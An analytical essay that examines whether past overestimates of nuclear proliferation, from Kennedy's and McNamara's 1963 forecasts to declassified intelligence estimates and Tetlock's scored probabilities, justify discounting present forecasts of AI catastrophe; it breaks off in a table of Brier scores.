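# What failed nuclear proliferation forecasts teach about reference classes for AI catastrophe

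## The argument from failed forecasts and what it assumes

Nuclear proliferation is the spread of nuclear weapons to states that did not have them. In March 1963, when four states had nuclear weapons, US President John F. Kennedy warned that without successful negotiations there might be ten such states by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975 (*The President's News Conference*, 1963). *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) lists nine today: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel.

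That gap between warning and outcome interests people who doubt current warnings about artificial intelligence. Some researchers think there is a serious possibility of an AI catastrophe, meaning an AI-caused event that kills a large share of humanity or permanently disempowers it. If well-informed people overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons, the last technology that seemed able to end civilization, perhaps their successors are overestimating the danger of AI. Forecasters regularly reason this way, often with good results, but whether the reasoning works here depends on several assumptions.

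### Reasoning from similar cases

A car insurer cannot know whether a particular customer will crash, so it sets the price from how often similar drivers crashed in the past. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) uses this example to explain the term "reference class", the set of past cases with which a forecaster compares a new one. Suppose the class is all drivers in the customer's city, and five in every hundred had an accident last year. The base rate, which is how often the outcome occurred within the reference class, is then five percent. An insurer who estimates from the base rate and ignores the customer's assurances about careful driving is taking the outside view. The inside view starts from the details of the particular case.

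The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed the two terms. In McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman illustrates them with a team that was writing a curriculum. He asked a colleague on the project how comparable teams had fared. The colleague estimated that 40 percent had failed and that the others had needed seven to ten years. Nothing in the team's own plans would have suggested such odds. Later research on forecasting supports asking how comparable cases turned out. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) cites psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that the best forecasters typically start from a base rate and then adjust it.

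The method's weak point is the choice of reference class. The insurer could use all drivers in the city, only those of the customer's age, or only those with the same car. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that such choices might change an estimate of accident risk by about 20 percent, which an insurer can tolerate. The choice is much more open for political events. Tetlock's example is a Greek exit from the euro, which a forecaster in 2015 could have treated as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement, or a forced change of currency.

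Freitas-Groff's work shows how much such a choice can change an estimate even when nobody disputes the history. One of the reference classes there consists of past inventions that an observer at the time might reasonably have feared would cause human extinction, though none did. Freitas-Groff starts from a Jeffreys prior, a standard assumption for someone who knows nothing yet about how often an event occurs. After *n* threatening inventions and no extinction, the estimated chance that the next one causes extinction is 1/(2*n* + 2). Choosing *n* requires a judgment about what counts as one case. Grouping the inventions into broad categories gives about ten cases and a chance of about 4.5 percent within ten years of the invention. Counting them one by one gives about a hundred cases and a chance of 0.5 percent, about a ninth as high.

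Critics call the resulting disputes "reference-class tennis", in which each side picks the class that suits it. Freitas-Groff grants the point but does not think it rules out using reference classes, since some are more plausible than others and the spread of answers is itself informative. That seems right, provided that people defend the classes they use.

The argument from proliferation uses a different kind of reference class, made up of forecasts that an analyst scores against what later happened. The base rate is how often experts who warned about a dangerous technology were right, or by how much they overshot. The argument is therefore about the reliability of forecasters, and it applies to AI only if today's forecasters share whatever made the earlier ones err.

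### The argument in five steps

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Forecasts of nuclear proliferation were much too high.
2. They were too high because the forecasters misjudged the danger, not because governments acted on the warnings.
3. The forecasts that people remember are a fair sample of the forecasts that experts made.
4. The causes of the error are also present in forecasts of AI catastrophe.
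5. Therefore forecasts of AI catastrophe deserve a discount, that is, a reduction by some factor because similar past forecasts were too high.

This argument is a reconstruction. Many writers argue from failed warnings in general, but I have found none who makes the whole case from proliferation to AI. The closest is Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the funder Longview Philanthropy, but he draws a different lesson from the same history. In *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, published in Asterisk, he argues that powerful technologies do not inevitably spread, because most states that could have built the bomb weighed the benefits and drawbacks and decided against it. He sees this as a reason to build rules and norms around AI, in the hope that they will work there too. A sceptic and an advocate of regulation can therefore agree on how many states have nuclear weapons and still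 disagree about what that implies for AI.

The best supported of the five claims is that the forecasts were too high. In *Predicting Proliferation*, a review for Brookings, Moeed Yusuf found that most forecasts were too pessimistic, and that independent experts' forecasts were more so than those of intelligence agencies.

It is harder to establish why the forecasts were too high, as Kennedy's shows. When a reporter asked whether he still had any hope of a treaty to ban nuclear tests, Kennedy gave his numbers as a reason to keep negotiating. He added the words "unless we are successful", so he was forecasting what would happen if the negotiations failed. Less than five months later, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The treaty was narrower than the ban Kennedy wanted, and it may have had little effect on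 the number of nuclear-armed states. But a critic who counts the forecast as a plain failure has to show that the treaty had little effect, because Kennedy was forecasting what would happen without one.

The claim about fair sampling also needs evidence. Robichaud describes a 1949 American intelligence report that gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union tested one within months. The report predicted when one country would get the bomb, not how many others would follow, but it was still a forecast about proliferation, and it underestimated the pace. Counting Kennedy's forecast but omitting this one makes the experts look more consistently alarmist than they were.

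How much the failed nuclear forecasts bear on AI depends on what caused the error. Robichaud attributes the pessimism partly to an assumption that the barriers to the bomb were technological rather than political. Analysts identified the states that would soon be able to build a weapon and assumed that they would build one. Some warnings about AI may rest on the same mistaken inference from what someone could do to what someone will do. Others rest on different grounds, such as a researcher's doubt that engineers can control a system more capable than themselves. That doubt concerns engineering, and a past mistake about the motives of governments is little evidence of whether it is justified.

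If the nuclear error had a more general cause, such as cognitive bias, that cause would presumably affect AI researchers too. The essay *Red teaming existential risk from AI* holds that experts share everyone else's cognitive biases, that their agreement is a poor substitute for evidence, and that readers should dismiss long-range forecasts made with low confidence. But cognitive bias does not necessarily make forecasts too alarming. To justify lowering estimates of AI risk, a critic needs to identify a bias that pushes estimates upward in both fields and explain the cases in which experts were caught by surprise.

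These claims can also all be partly true. If policy accounts for half of the gap between the forecasts and the outcome, the other half is still error and may support a smaller discount.

### Spread, use and catastrophe

A forecast about a dangerous technology may concern its spread (how many actors obtain it), its use (whether any of them uses it to do harm), or catastrophe (harm that reaches a large share of humanity). People who warn about a technology often conflate the three, because they fear its spread for what it might lead to.

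Kennedy did so in 1963. He gave figures for the spread of nuclear weapons, but he called the prospect the greatest possible danger because the weapons might be used. He said that human history had held more war than peace and that peoples are strongly reluctant to accept defeat. Only the figures can be clearly scored. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but that does not show that the chance of use was low in 1963 or that it is low now.

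A small number of nuclear-armed states also doesn't imply a small capacity for destruction. Robichaud points out that efforts to limit the number of nuclear-armed states were more successful than efforts to limit their arsenals. When the Cold War ended, the United States and the Soviet Union had 57,000 nuclear weapons between them. Kristensen and Korda put the world total at about 12,187 warheads in January 2026. A forecaster in the 1960s could have been badly wrong about how many states would build the bomb and still have been right that two of them might destroy much of the world.

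The nuclear forecasts that analysts can score are mainly about how widely weapons would spread, whereas the disputed AI forecasts are about catastrophe. The nuclear record is most directly relevant to predictions of how many companies, governments or criminal groups will obtain a dangerous AI capability. It is also relevant to catastrophes that depend on wide access, such as AI helping more and more groups to make a pathogen. If the feared catastrophe is one developer losing control of one system, the number of owners hardly matters, so learning that experts overestimate that number would barely change the estimated risk.

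### The wider argument from failed warnings

Writers who dismiss AI warnings on historical grounds usually pass over proliferation and point to a longer list of disasters that never came. James A. Lewis, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, argues bluntly in the center's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* that AI is the latest in a series of panics, all of them wrong. His list includes a magazine's announcement in 1964 that the age of famine had begun, claims in the early 1970s that the earth could not sustain four billion people, and a warning in 2019 that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions in a short time. Lewis contrasts that warning with the seven million deaths from Covid-19 over three years. The example fits his list poorly because, although the forecast overstated the toll, it correctly predicted a pandemic, which arrived almost at once. Lewis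 also exempts nuclear war from the list, as the one technological threat to humanity's existence that was real.

Ben Landau-Taylor makes a more careful version of the argument in *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, an April 2026 essay in Palladium. Landau-Taylor dates popular fear of a technological apocalypse to the years after the First World War, when statesmen expected air power to wipe out European civilization. After 1945 the public feared the blast of nuclear weapons, then worldwide fallout, and in the 1980s nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities would cause farming to collapse. The essay also covers predictions from the same period of mass starvation, exhausted minerals and an uninhabitably hot planet, but it doesn't include nuclear proliferation among its cases.

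Landau-Taylor argues that each popular fear follows much the same course. Intellectuals describe a process that would end civilization if taken to its extreme, and their reasoning is usually sound given its assumptions. Some of them then use looser reasoning to describe vividly how this could happen within a decade or two. Activists and journalists drop the caveats. After 20 or 30 years most people lose interest, often without anyone having refuted the original argument. On this account, the mistake is to infer that a catastrophe will happen soon because it is possible in principle.

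The essay's conclusion about AI is modest. Landau-Taylor writes that the technology of 2026 "does not seem especially close" to destroying civilization, but that the power of technology to destroy does grow over time, and that each prediction has its own reasoning, which needs its own evaluation. The history is meant to put readers on guard against arguments with missing steps, and it cannot do much more than that. The public appetite for stories of doom doesn't help distinguish false alarms from true ones, because both would find an audience. The judgment that AI is not close to destroying civilization would need evidence about what the systems can do, and the essay offers little.

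Its list is also less uniform than it looks. Landau-Taylor credits the interwar forecasters of air war with foreseeing the bombing of cities, though they greatly overrated its effects. Counting the pollution warnings as simple errors ignores the cleanup. Most wealthy countries required industry to filter and treat its waste during the 1970s, and manufacturers replaced the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

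The essay *Memetic Judo #1* treats the argument that prophets of doom have always been wrong as a technically valid but weak induction from past cases. Freitas-Groff's formula gives a rough measure of this weakness. After ten threatening inventions without an extinction, it still puts the chance that the next one causes extinction at one in 22, if nothing else is known about it. A clean record lowers the estimate only slowly, and any specific evidence about the new case can easily outweigh it.

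The blogger Scott Alexander raised a more basic objection in reply to a comparison between present fears of AI and past fears of coffee. He argues that everyone already knew some past fears were groundless, so one more example adds nothing. One could just as easily list dangers that people took too lightly, such as tobacco, lead in gasoline and the painkiller OxyContin. A list of false alarms would show that the next alarm is probably false only if false alarms outnumbered neglected dangers, and nobody who uses the argument has counted both. The weight of an example also depends on how the speaker found it. Someone who went looking for groundless fears was bound to find one. An example from an unbiased survey of past fears would be some evidence, but it would matter little when there is direct evidence about the danger itself.

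Alexander admits that his own side argues the same way. The computer scientist Stuart Russell likes to recall that Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from the atom less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. This story shows that eminent people can be wrong about what is impossible, which nobody doubted, but it doesn't change the odds of superhuman AI.

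Proliferation forecasts answer this objection better than coffee does. There are many of them, they concern a single quantity, and many name countries or dates, so a historian can collect them without regard to how they turned out and count both hits and misses. People now quote Kennedy's figure because it was wrong, so that figure alone does not answer the objection.

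## What was forecast about the spread of nuclear weapons, and what happened

Much of the record of proliferation forecasts is now public, including many forecasts that were secret at the time. Yusuf's 2009 survey for Brookings covers six decades of American intelligence reports and English-language scholarship. The National Security Archive's *National Intelligence Estimates of the Nuclear Proliferation Problem* (2005) reproduces many of the formerly secret documents. A National Intelligence Estimate is a joint judgment by the US intelligence agencies, coordinated in this period by the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA).

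These forecasts are hard to score because they are different kinds of claim. Some are about capability, such as the claim that Canada could build a bomb within ten years if it chose to. Others are about intent, such as whether the Swedish government wanted a bomb. Relatively few are predictions that a given country will have the bomb by a given date. Canada's decision not to build a bomb does not refute the claim that it could have, but later writers often count such claims as failed predictions.

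The count also depends on when a country is considered a nuclear state. The usual marker is its first test, but Israel has never openly tested and South Africa built its weapons in secret, so this count uses their first usable weapons instead. The United States became the first nuclear state in 1945, followed by the Soviet Union in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960, China in 1964, Israel in 1967 and India in 1974. South Africa became the eighth around 1979. Pakistan, the ninth, could assemble a weapon by the late 1980s but did not test one until 1998. South Africa later dismantled its arsenal, which brought the number back to eight until North Korea's first test in 2006. The count leaves out Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, which had Soviet weapons on their soil after 1991 and gave them up.

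### From the Soviet bomb to the "Nth country"

Unlike the famous forecasts, the earliest ones underestimated how fast nuclear weapons would spread. In 1946 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could produce a bomb between 1950 and 1953. Two years later analysts gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable. According to Yusuf, the CIA repeated the 1953 date in a report it circulated five days before the Soviet test of August 1949. The test came almost a year before the date analysts had considered the earliest possible. Nobody doubted that Stalin wanted a bomb, so analysts only had to forecast how quickly Soviet engineers could build one.

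By 1957 officials had begun to worry about which country would be the fourth to get nuclear weapons, and the State Department asked for an estimate. That June, US intelligence agencies reported that an increasing number of countries were nearly certain to obtain nuclear weapons over the next decade. They judged that Canada, France and Sweden could each do so with their own resources, though Canada was the least inclined to. They gave Japan an even chance of building a bomb, and thought China, Israel and Australia would need major foreign help to acquire even one weapon in ten years.

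The National Security Archive calls the estimate's general conclusion pessimistic, but it came true. The number of nuclear states rose from three to six by 1967. The analysts were mostly wrong about which countries would build the bomb. France did (it had already taken the basic decisions, which the analysts did not know), but the other two newcomers were China and Israel. Sweden and Japan never built one. The estimate therefore rates highly if scored only on the total, but not if scored on the countries.

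The next estimate, in 1958, dropped the sweeping prediction and discussed the candidates' motives at greater length. At the US embassy in Stockholm, the economics counselor thought it exaggerated Sweden's potential, while the Army attaché broadly agreed with it. In their own review, the intelligence agencies complained that their sources on French plans were not good enough.

France tested its first bomb in February 1960, and the "fourth country problem" became known as the "Nth country problem", since nobody could say how many more countries would follow. According to the September 1960 estimate, China had almost certainly started a weapons program and could test a device between 1962 and 1964. China tested one in October 1964. The analysts thought that Sweden would need seven or eight years to build a bomb and West Germany six to eight, but that neither was likely to try unless circumstances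 changed. They listed seven more countries, including Italy and Australia, that might become able to build a weapon but showed no interest in doing so.

Outside government, the most systematic study came from the National Planning Association, an American research group. Its 1960 report used indicators of industrial and technical strength and concluded that 12 countries could each make a few plutonium weapons within five years: Belgium, Canada, China, Czechoslovakia, France, East Germany, West Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Sweden and Switzerland. Three of them eventually built the bomb, but the report assessed which countries could build weapons, not which would, so this doesn't mean that only a quarter of its forecasts were right. A more telling fault is that Israel, which had a weapon seven years later, is not among the 12 or in the two lower tiers that Yusuf reproduces. Indicators of industrial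 strength favored countries with large economies over small countries that were determined to build a weapon.

Some writers did predict that countries able to build nuclear weapons would build them. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country physically able to make atomic weapons had yet resisted doing so. His reference class had four members. Canada, which had worked with the Americans and British on nuclear energy since the Second World War, was arguably already a counterexample.

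The British writers Leonard Beaton and John Maddox made a more careful forecast in their 1962 book *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*. For each of ten countries, they gave the date by which it could have a bomb and, separately, its attitude towards getting one. They described the mood as "nuclear" only in China and West Germany, and West Germany was seeking an arrangement with its allies. They thought the right incentives could deter countries from building the bomb, and cited India, Sweden, Israel and Canada as states that could build weapons and had chosen not to. They expected this to continue, but optimists could also mistake a government's present position for a lasting one. Sweden and Canada kept to their choice, while India and Israel went on to build the bomb, Israel a year before the earliest date in their table.

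### McNamara's eight countries

The best-known forecasts date from early 1963. On 12 February, Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara sent Kennedy a secret memorandum on the spread of nuclear weapons with and without a test ban. According to Lavoy's *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation* (2004), McNamara thought eight more states might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. He thought many more might follow as the cost fell to between a half and a fifth of its 1963 level.

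If we treat McNamara's list as a prediction, it named too many states but omitted none that acquired the bomb in the ten years it covered. Two of the eight, China and Israel, had the bomb by 1973. India tested one in May 1974, and South Africa built its first weapon about five years later. The other four never built one.

The memorandum also contained the information needed to shorten its list of eight states. Lavoy reproduces a table in which McNamara estimated the number of years to a first test for many countries and rated their motivation. The entries for the eight listed states were as follows.

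| Country | Years to first test | Motivation | First weapon or test |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0–1 | High | 1964 |
| Israel | 2–3 | Moderate to high | 1967 |
| West Germany | 4–5 | Moderate | None |
| India | 4–5 | Low, but depends on China | 1974 |
| Sweden | 2–3 | Unclear | None |
| Japan | 5–6 | Very low, but depends on China | None |
| Australia | Unclear | Low | None |
| South Africa | Not in the table | Not in the table | About 1979 |

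Keeping only the countries that could test within ten years and had at least "moderate to high" motivation leaves China and Israel, apart from France, which already had the bomb. That is the correct list for 1973. Egypt, then called the United Arab Republic, had the same motivation rating as Israel but was more than ten years from a test. This rule is easy to devise with hindsight, and India and South Africa show that low or unrated motivation could change. Still, most of the excess in the original list came from including countries that could build a weapon but had little apparent wish to, rather than from errors in the technical estimates.

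### What Kennedy said

At his press conference on 21 March, Kennedy said he feared that there would be "10 nuclear powers instead of 4" by 1970. He then spoke of the possibility that a president in the 1970s would face a world in which "15 or 20 or 25 nations" had the weapons. The figure of 25 comes from this second, looser remark about the decade as a whole. All of these figures are totals that include the four existing nuclear powers.

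Later accounts often restate Kennedy's forecast in ways that make it look worse than it was. Yusuf writes that Kennedy predicted 15 to 25 new nuclear states. Knox and Squassoni (2021), in *The Next Fifty Years of Nuclear Proliferation*, give the figure as up to 25 new states within a decade. Gard (2012), in *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*, quotes the figures nearly word for word but compares today's nine nuclear states with the 25.

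Scoring Kennedy's forecast from the transcript is fairer. He forecast ten nuclear states in 1970, when there were six, and 15 or 20 in 1975, when there were seven. His totals were about 1.7 times the actual number for 1970 and two to three times for 1975. Four states already had the bomb when he spoke, so it may be more sensible to count only the additions. His figures imply six new states by 1970, when there were two, and 11 to 16 by 1975, when there were three, so they were three to five times too high. A critic who wants to derive a discount from the forecast first has to choose between these measures and decide how to treat Kennedy's proviso about the negotiations.

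It is also unclear how much analysis lay behind Kennedy's numbers. Lavoy says Kennedy based them on McNamara's memorandum, but McNamara's eight additions would have made 12 nuclear states by 1973, below the range Kennedy gave for 1975. Kennedy had already spoken of 10 to 20 nations besides China more than two years before the memorandum, in a televised debate with Richard Nixon in October 1960. His later numbers may have come as much from his campaign as from the Pentagon.

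### The secret estimates of 1963 to 1966

Three months after the press conference, the intelligence agencies finished a much less alarming assessment. The CIA's *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (1963) also found that eight countries, in addition to France, had the means to develop nuclear weapons within a decade. The declassified text lists Canada and Italy where McNamara had Australia and South Africa. Lavoy had presumed that the two lists were the same, because the names in the assessment were long secret.

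The agencies judged that only China, of the eight countries on their list, had started a weapons program. They thought Israel would probably try to produce a weapon in the next several years unless outside pressure deterred it. They thought the other six would probably develop their civilian nuclear programs, in some cases close to the point where they could quickly build a bomb. They concluded that "there will not be widespread proliferation of nuclear weapons over the next 10 years".

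That forecast was right, since China and Israel had acquired the bomb by June 1973 and none of the other six had. The agencies also reasoned well. They estimated that a minimal program, producing one or two crude weapons a year, would cost $140 million to $180 million up to the first test, which many countries could afford. They inferred that political and military considerations would probably matter more than wealth or technical skill. Yusuf argues that early forecasters put too much weight on technology and that the Chinese test of 1964 exposed the mistake. American intelligence had avoided that mistake, at least in this estimate, more than a year before the test.

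The forecast of China's first nuclear test got the timing right partly by luck, because the analysts had misunderstood the Chinese program. The agencies thought that China might test a device by early 1964 but that late 1964 or later was more likely, and the test came on 16 October 1964. They based this estimate on how much plutonium a small Chinese reactor could produce, but the bomb used highly enriched uranium, which the CIA had not expected China to have ready before 1966.

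The Chinese test made the agencies more worried about India but did little to improve their assessment of Israel. Days later, *Prospects for a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Over the Next Decade* (1964) again ruled out widespread proliferation and named India as the only new state likely to develop the bomb. It put the odds at better than even that India would decide to develop it within a few years, but India took nearly ten. *Declassified 1964 National Intelligence Estimate Predicts India's Bomb But Not Israel's* (Burr, 2012) points out that the agencies wrongly believed Israel had not yet decided whether to build the bomb. A CIA paper that December said Israel had probably decided against it. According to the historian Avner Cohen, Israel had an operational weapon by May 1967.

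Forecasts from outside the intelligence agencies were more pessimistic. In January 1965 the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation, which President Lyndon Johnson had appointed and Roswell Gilpatric chaired, warned that the world was fast approaching a point of no return. The forecast was conditional, because the committee also believed that a major American effort had a good chance of halting or slowing the spread.

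A year later, in *The Likelihood of Further Nuclear Proliferation* (1966), the agencies still saw India as the only country likely to start a weapons program in the next several years. They called Israel a serious contender. They thought Pakistan, Egypt and South Africa would probably want the bomb but would need substantial outside help. Historians disagree about how accurate this estimate was. Yusuf considers the judgment on India correct. The Wilson Center's summary says the estimate overstated the chance of an Indian bomb, because India did not produce one within a few years. Lavoy notes that India had by then been working covertly towards a bomb for more than a decade and could have had one a few years before 1974 if its government had ordered a crash program. The estimate was about right on India's capability, but it put India's decision too early and underestimated South Africa, which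 built six weapons.

### Alarm after the Chinese and Indian tests

Beaton had changed his mind by 1966. In *Must the Bomb Spread?* he suggested that Canada, Germany, Sweden, Switzerland, Italy, Egypt, Pakistan and South Africa could join the nuclear states between 1975 and 1985. He thought there could be 32 nuclear states by 1995, including the Netherlands, Greece, Indonesia and Mexico, although arms control might prevent this. Pakistan and South Africa did build weapons, but none of the 16 countries that he thought might follow by 1995 did, and there were eight nuclear states that year. Yusuf calls this perhaps the most pessimistic scenario of the Cold War, yet Beaton had also co-written the period's most optimistic book. China tested a bomb between the two books, and Beaton seems to have drawn a very large conclusion from that single case.

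India's test in 1974 had a similar effect on the government. *Prospects for Further Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1974), a special estimate, still distinguished between ability and choice. It said that many countries would be able to produce nuclear weapons in the 1980s, but that politics would chiefly determine how many did. A CIA research study in December 1975 was gloomier. It named ten countries with both the potential and the incentive to develop nuclear explosives: Taiwan, South Korea, Pakistan, Argentina, Brazil, Libya, South Africa, Iran, Egypt and Spain. It saw no hope of preventing proliferation and advised the United States to try to delay and space out the new arrivals. Of the ten, only Pakistan and South Africa built the bomb. The study claimed to have considered motives as well as means, so confusing the two does not explain its poor result, but a state with an incentive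 to build the bomb can have stronger reasons not to.

The table sets out the main forecasts with their scores.

| Date | Forecaster | Claim | Kind of claim | Horizon | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1948–49 | US intelligence | First Soviet bomb most probable in mid-1953 | Prediction | 1953 | Tested August 1949 |
| June 1957 | National Intelligence Estimate | More states will get the bomb; Canada, France and Sweden can build it unaided | Prediction of a rise; capability of named states | 1967 | Rose from three to six: France, China, Israel |
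| Sept. 1960 | National Intelligence Estimate | China could test in 1962–64; Sweden and West Germany able within eight years but unlikely to try | Capability and intent | 1968 | China tested in 1964; the others abstained |
| 1960 | National Planning Association | 12 countries could make a few weapons | Capability | 1965 | France and China did by 1965, India in 1974 |
| 1962 | Beaton and Maddox | Ten countries able by 1971; incentives can restrain most | Capability and intent | 1971 | China and Israel built it by 1971, India in 1974 |
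| Feb. 1963 | McNamara | Eight new states might acquire it | Capability, usually read as prediction | 1973 | Two on time, four eventually |
| March 1963 | Kennedy | Perhaps 10 nuclear states by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975, unless talks succeed | Conditional forecast | 1970, 1975 | Six, then seven |
| June 1963 | CIA | Eight states able; China active, Israel likely to try; no widespread spread | Capability, intent and prediction | 1973 | China and Israel only |
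| Oct. 1964 | National Intelligence Estimate | India the only likely new nuclear state | Prediction | 1974 | India tested in 1974; Israel missed |
| Jan. 1966 | National Intelligence Estimate | India likely to start a program; Israel a serious contender | Intent | Several years | Israel armed by 1967; India tested in 1974 |
| 1966 | Beaton | Eight more states in 1975–85; 32 in all by 1995 | Prediction, unless arms control intervened | 1995 | Two of the eight; eight in all in 1995 |
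| Dec. 1975 | CIA research study | Ten countries with potential and incentive | Capability and intent | None given | Two of the ten |

### How well Yusuf's conclusions hold up

The first premise of the argument from proliferation, that the forecasts were much too high, looks weaker once the secret ones are included. It fits Kennedy's forecast, Beaton's second book and the 1975 CIA study, but it fits the lists of capable countries only if they are read as predictions. It does not fit the estimates given to the government in 1963 and 1964, which predicted no widespread proliferation, and forecasts of the Soviet bomb erred in the opposite direction.

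This agrees with Yusuf's finding that independent experts were more pessimistic than the intelligence agencies. The clearest comparison is from 1966, when the agencies expected one country to start a program soon and Beaton foresaw dozens of nuclear states within 30 years. But independent experts were not always more pessimistic. Beaton and Maddox were comparatively hopeful in 1962, and Yusuf himself says that after the Chinese test the agencies became about as pessimistic as the outsiders. Access to secret information did not guarantee good judgment either. In 1957 the agencies forecast that the Soviet Union would have up to 500 intercontinental missiles by mid-1961. The real number was four, but the agencies consistently underestimated Soviet medium-range missiles.

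Yusuf also finds that every country that eventually built nuclear weapons had been on the lists of suspects. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the lists were long. The forecasts from 1957 to 1975 together name 36 countries, including those in the lower tiers, and six of them went on to build the bomb: France, China, Israel, India, South Africa and Pakistan. North Korea is on none of these lists. Yusuf's finding holds for it only because later analysts added it, long after most of the famous forecasts appeared.

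His third finding, that forecasters misjudged the timing in both directions, holds up better. The Soviet Union was years earlier than forecast, Israel was ahead of what the agencies expected in 1964, and India was later than forecast. Yusuf overstates when he says that intelligence completely missed China's progress, because the estimates of 1960 and June 1963 both allowed for a test in 1964. The April 1962 estimate said that the test might slip several years beyond 1963. The agencies revised their view of China more than once, so their accuracy depends on which estimate one picks.

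The errors in these forecasts vary so much that it is hard to derive a single correction factor from them. Counting only new nuclear states, McNamara's list was four times too long at its deadline, Kennedy's figures were three to five times too high, and Beaton's 1966 total for 1995 implied 27 additions when the net gain was three, while the June 1963 estimate needs no correction. The forecasts are also far from independent, because they overlap in time and subject and were based on much of the same information.

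### The outlook in late 2026

Kristensen and Korda still counted nine nuclear-armed countries in January 2026. North Korea was the last to join them, 20 years ago, and no more than two countries have joined in any decade since the 1960s.

Iran, one of the ten countries the CIA listed in 1975, is now the most closely watched candidate. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed its nuclear sites. Iran responded by suspending cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that civilian nuclear programs stay civilian. In September the United Nations sanctions that a 2015 agreement had lifted came back into force. The United States attacked again in February 2026, according to a statement on the 28th from the Council for a Livable World, the advocacy group that published Gard's article. Bombing can reduce a country's capability for a time by destroying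 equipment, but it may also strengthen the government's wish for a deterrent, which is much harder for outsiders to observe than damage to a building.

The attacks have also put pressure on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, under which most countries renounce nuclear weapons and accept inspections, while the five recognized nuclear states promise to work towards disarmament. North Korea left the treaty in 2003. Iran has threatened to do the same, and during the fighting in June 2025 its parliament began preparing a bill to withdraw. Separately, disarmament suffered a setback in February 2026, when New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired.

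Analysts today are more reluctant than their predecessors to predict how many countries will have nuclear weapons. *Toward a More Proliferated World?* (Brewer, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Center for a New American Security and CSIS, identifies seven trends that could encourage proliferation over the following 10 to 20 years, including allies' declining trust in American protection, the rise of authoritarian leaders and the weakening of sanctions. The study was published in September 2020, before the attacks on Iran, and examines South Korea, Saudi Arabia and Turkey in detail. Brewer and colleagues explicitly decline to predict how many nuclear states there will be or to assess thoroughly how likely any one country is to become one.

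The forecasts in Squassoni's collection are similarly cautious, and not all of them predict that the pressure will rise. Rebecca Davis Gibbons argues that weaker cooperation among the United States, Russia and China will damage the NPT. Ankit Panda thinks new technologies will make it harder for a newcomer to build a nuclear force that could survive an attack, which might make the bomb less attractive. Knox and Squassoni predict only that some states will continue to want nuclear weapons for as long as the weapons exist.

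Brewer and colleagues were right that prospects for arms control between Washington and Moscow were poor. It won't be clear until the 2030s whether the trends they describe will produce more nuclear states. Even then, their forecast will be hard to judge as right or wrong, because they gave neither a number nor a probability.

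## How accurate experts' probabilities of proliferation were

Numerical probabilities make forecasts easier to test, but only when many forecasts are scored together. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) uses the example of a general who sees a 70 percent chance of winning a battle and then loses. The general may have judged badly or may just have been unlucky. If many generals make the same forecast, anyone can check whether they win about 70 percent of the battles, as they should. Scoring every forecast also keeps memorable failures from counting more than forgotten successes.

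National security rarely offers such data. Important events are rare, officials seldom state probabilities, and the most important judgments are often secret. *Assessing Estimative Accuracy* argues that American intelligence agencies could systematically score their own estimates but don't. In a rougher check, Miller (2021) examined close to 200 American assessments of foreign countries' nuclear intentions from 1957 to 1966 and found that nearly 80 percent of the testable ones were correct. The assessments were highly inaccurate in the late 1950s and highly accurate in the 1960s, which Miller attributes to learning from the early failures. These results fit the agencies' good forecast of June 1963, but they don't show whether events that analysts called probable happened as often as the word implies.

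### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997

The best numerical evidence comes from a side exercise in Philip Tetlock's research on political experts. He asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997 how likely various countries were to become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. Four of the 13 and 11 of the 34 were experts on proliferation or nuclear weapons, and the others were well-educated generalists. Each list had 21 candidates, including a single entry for any terrorist group. A country counted as a declared nuclear power if it announced that it had nuclear weapons and carried out at least one verifiable test. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored all the forecasts in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* after the last ones came due in 2022.

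Three countries changed status: India and Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. Pakistan and North Korea were on both lists and India only on the first, so there were five changes in 42 questions over 25 years, a base rate of 12 percent.

The main measure was the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For example, a forecaster who in 1997 gave North Korea a 70 percent chance of testing a nuclear weapon by 2022 and Sweden a 10 percent chance would score (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 for North Korea and (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 for Sweden, an average of 0.05. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst score, and a person who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25.

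Low scores are easy to get when most countries never build a bomb, so it is better to compare the forecasters with simple rules. Giving every country a probability of zero would have scored 0.08. Giving every country the period's true base rate, which nobody could have known in advance, would have scored 0.07. Non-experts averaged 0.057 and experts 0.034.

The table shows the results by horizon. The average error is the mean forecast minus the base rate, in percentage points, so a positive number is an overestimate.

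| Horizon | Base rate | Experts' average error | Non-experts' average error | Experts' Brier score | Non-experts' Brier score | Brier score of the base-rate rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2% | +1 | +3 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 10 years | 10% | −1 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
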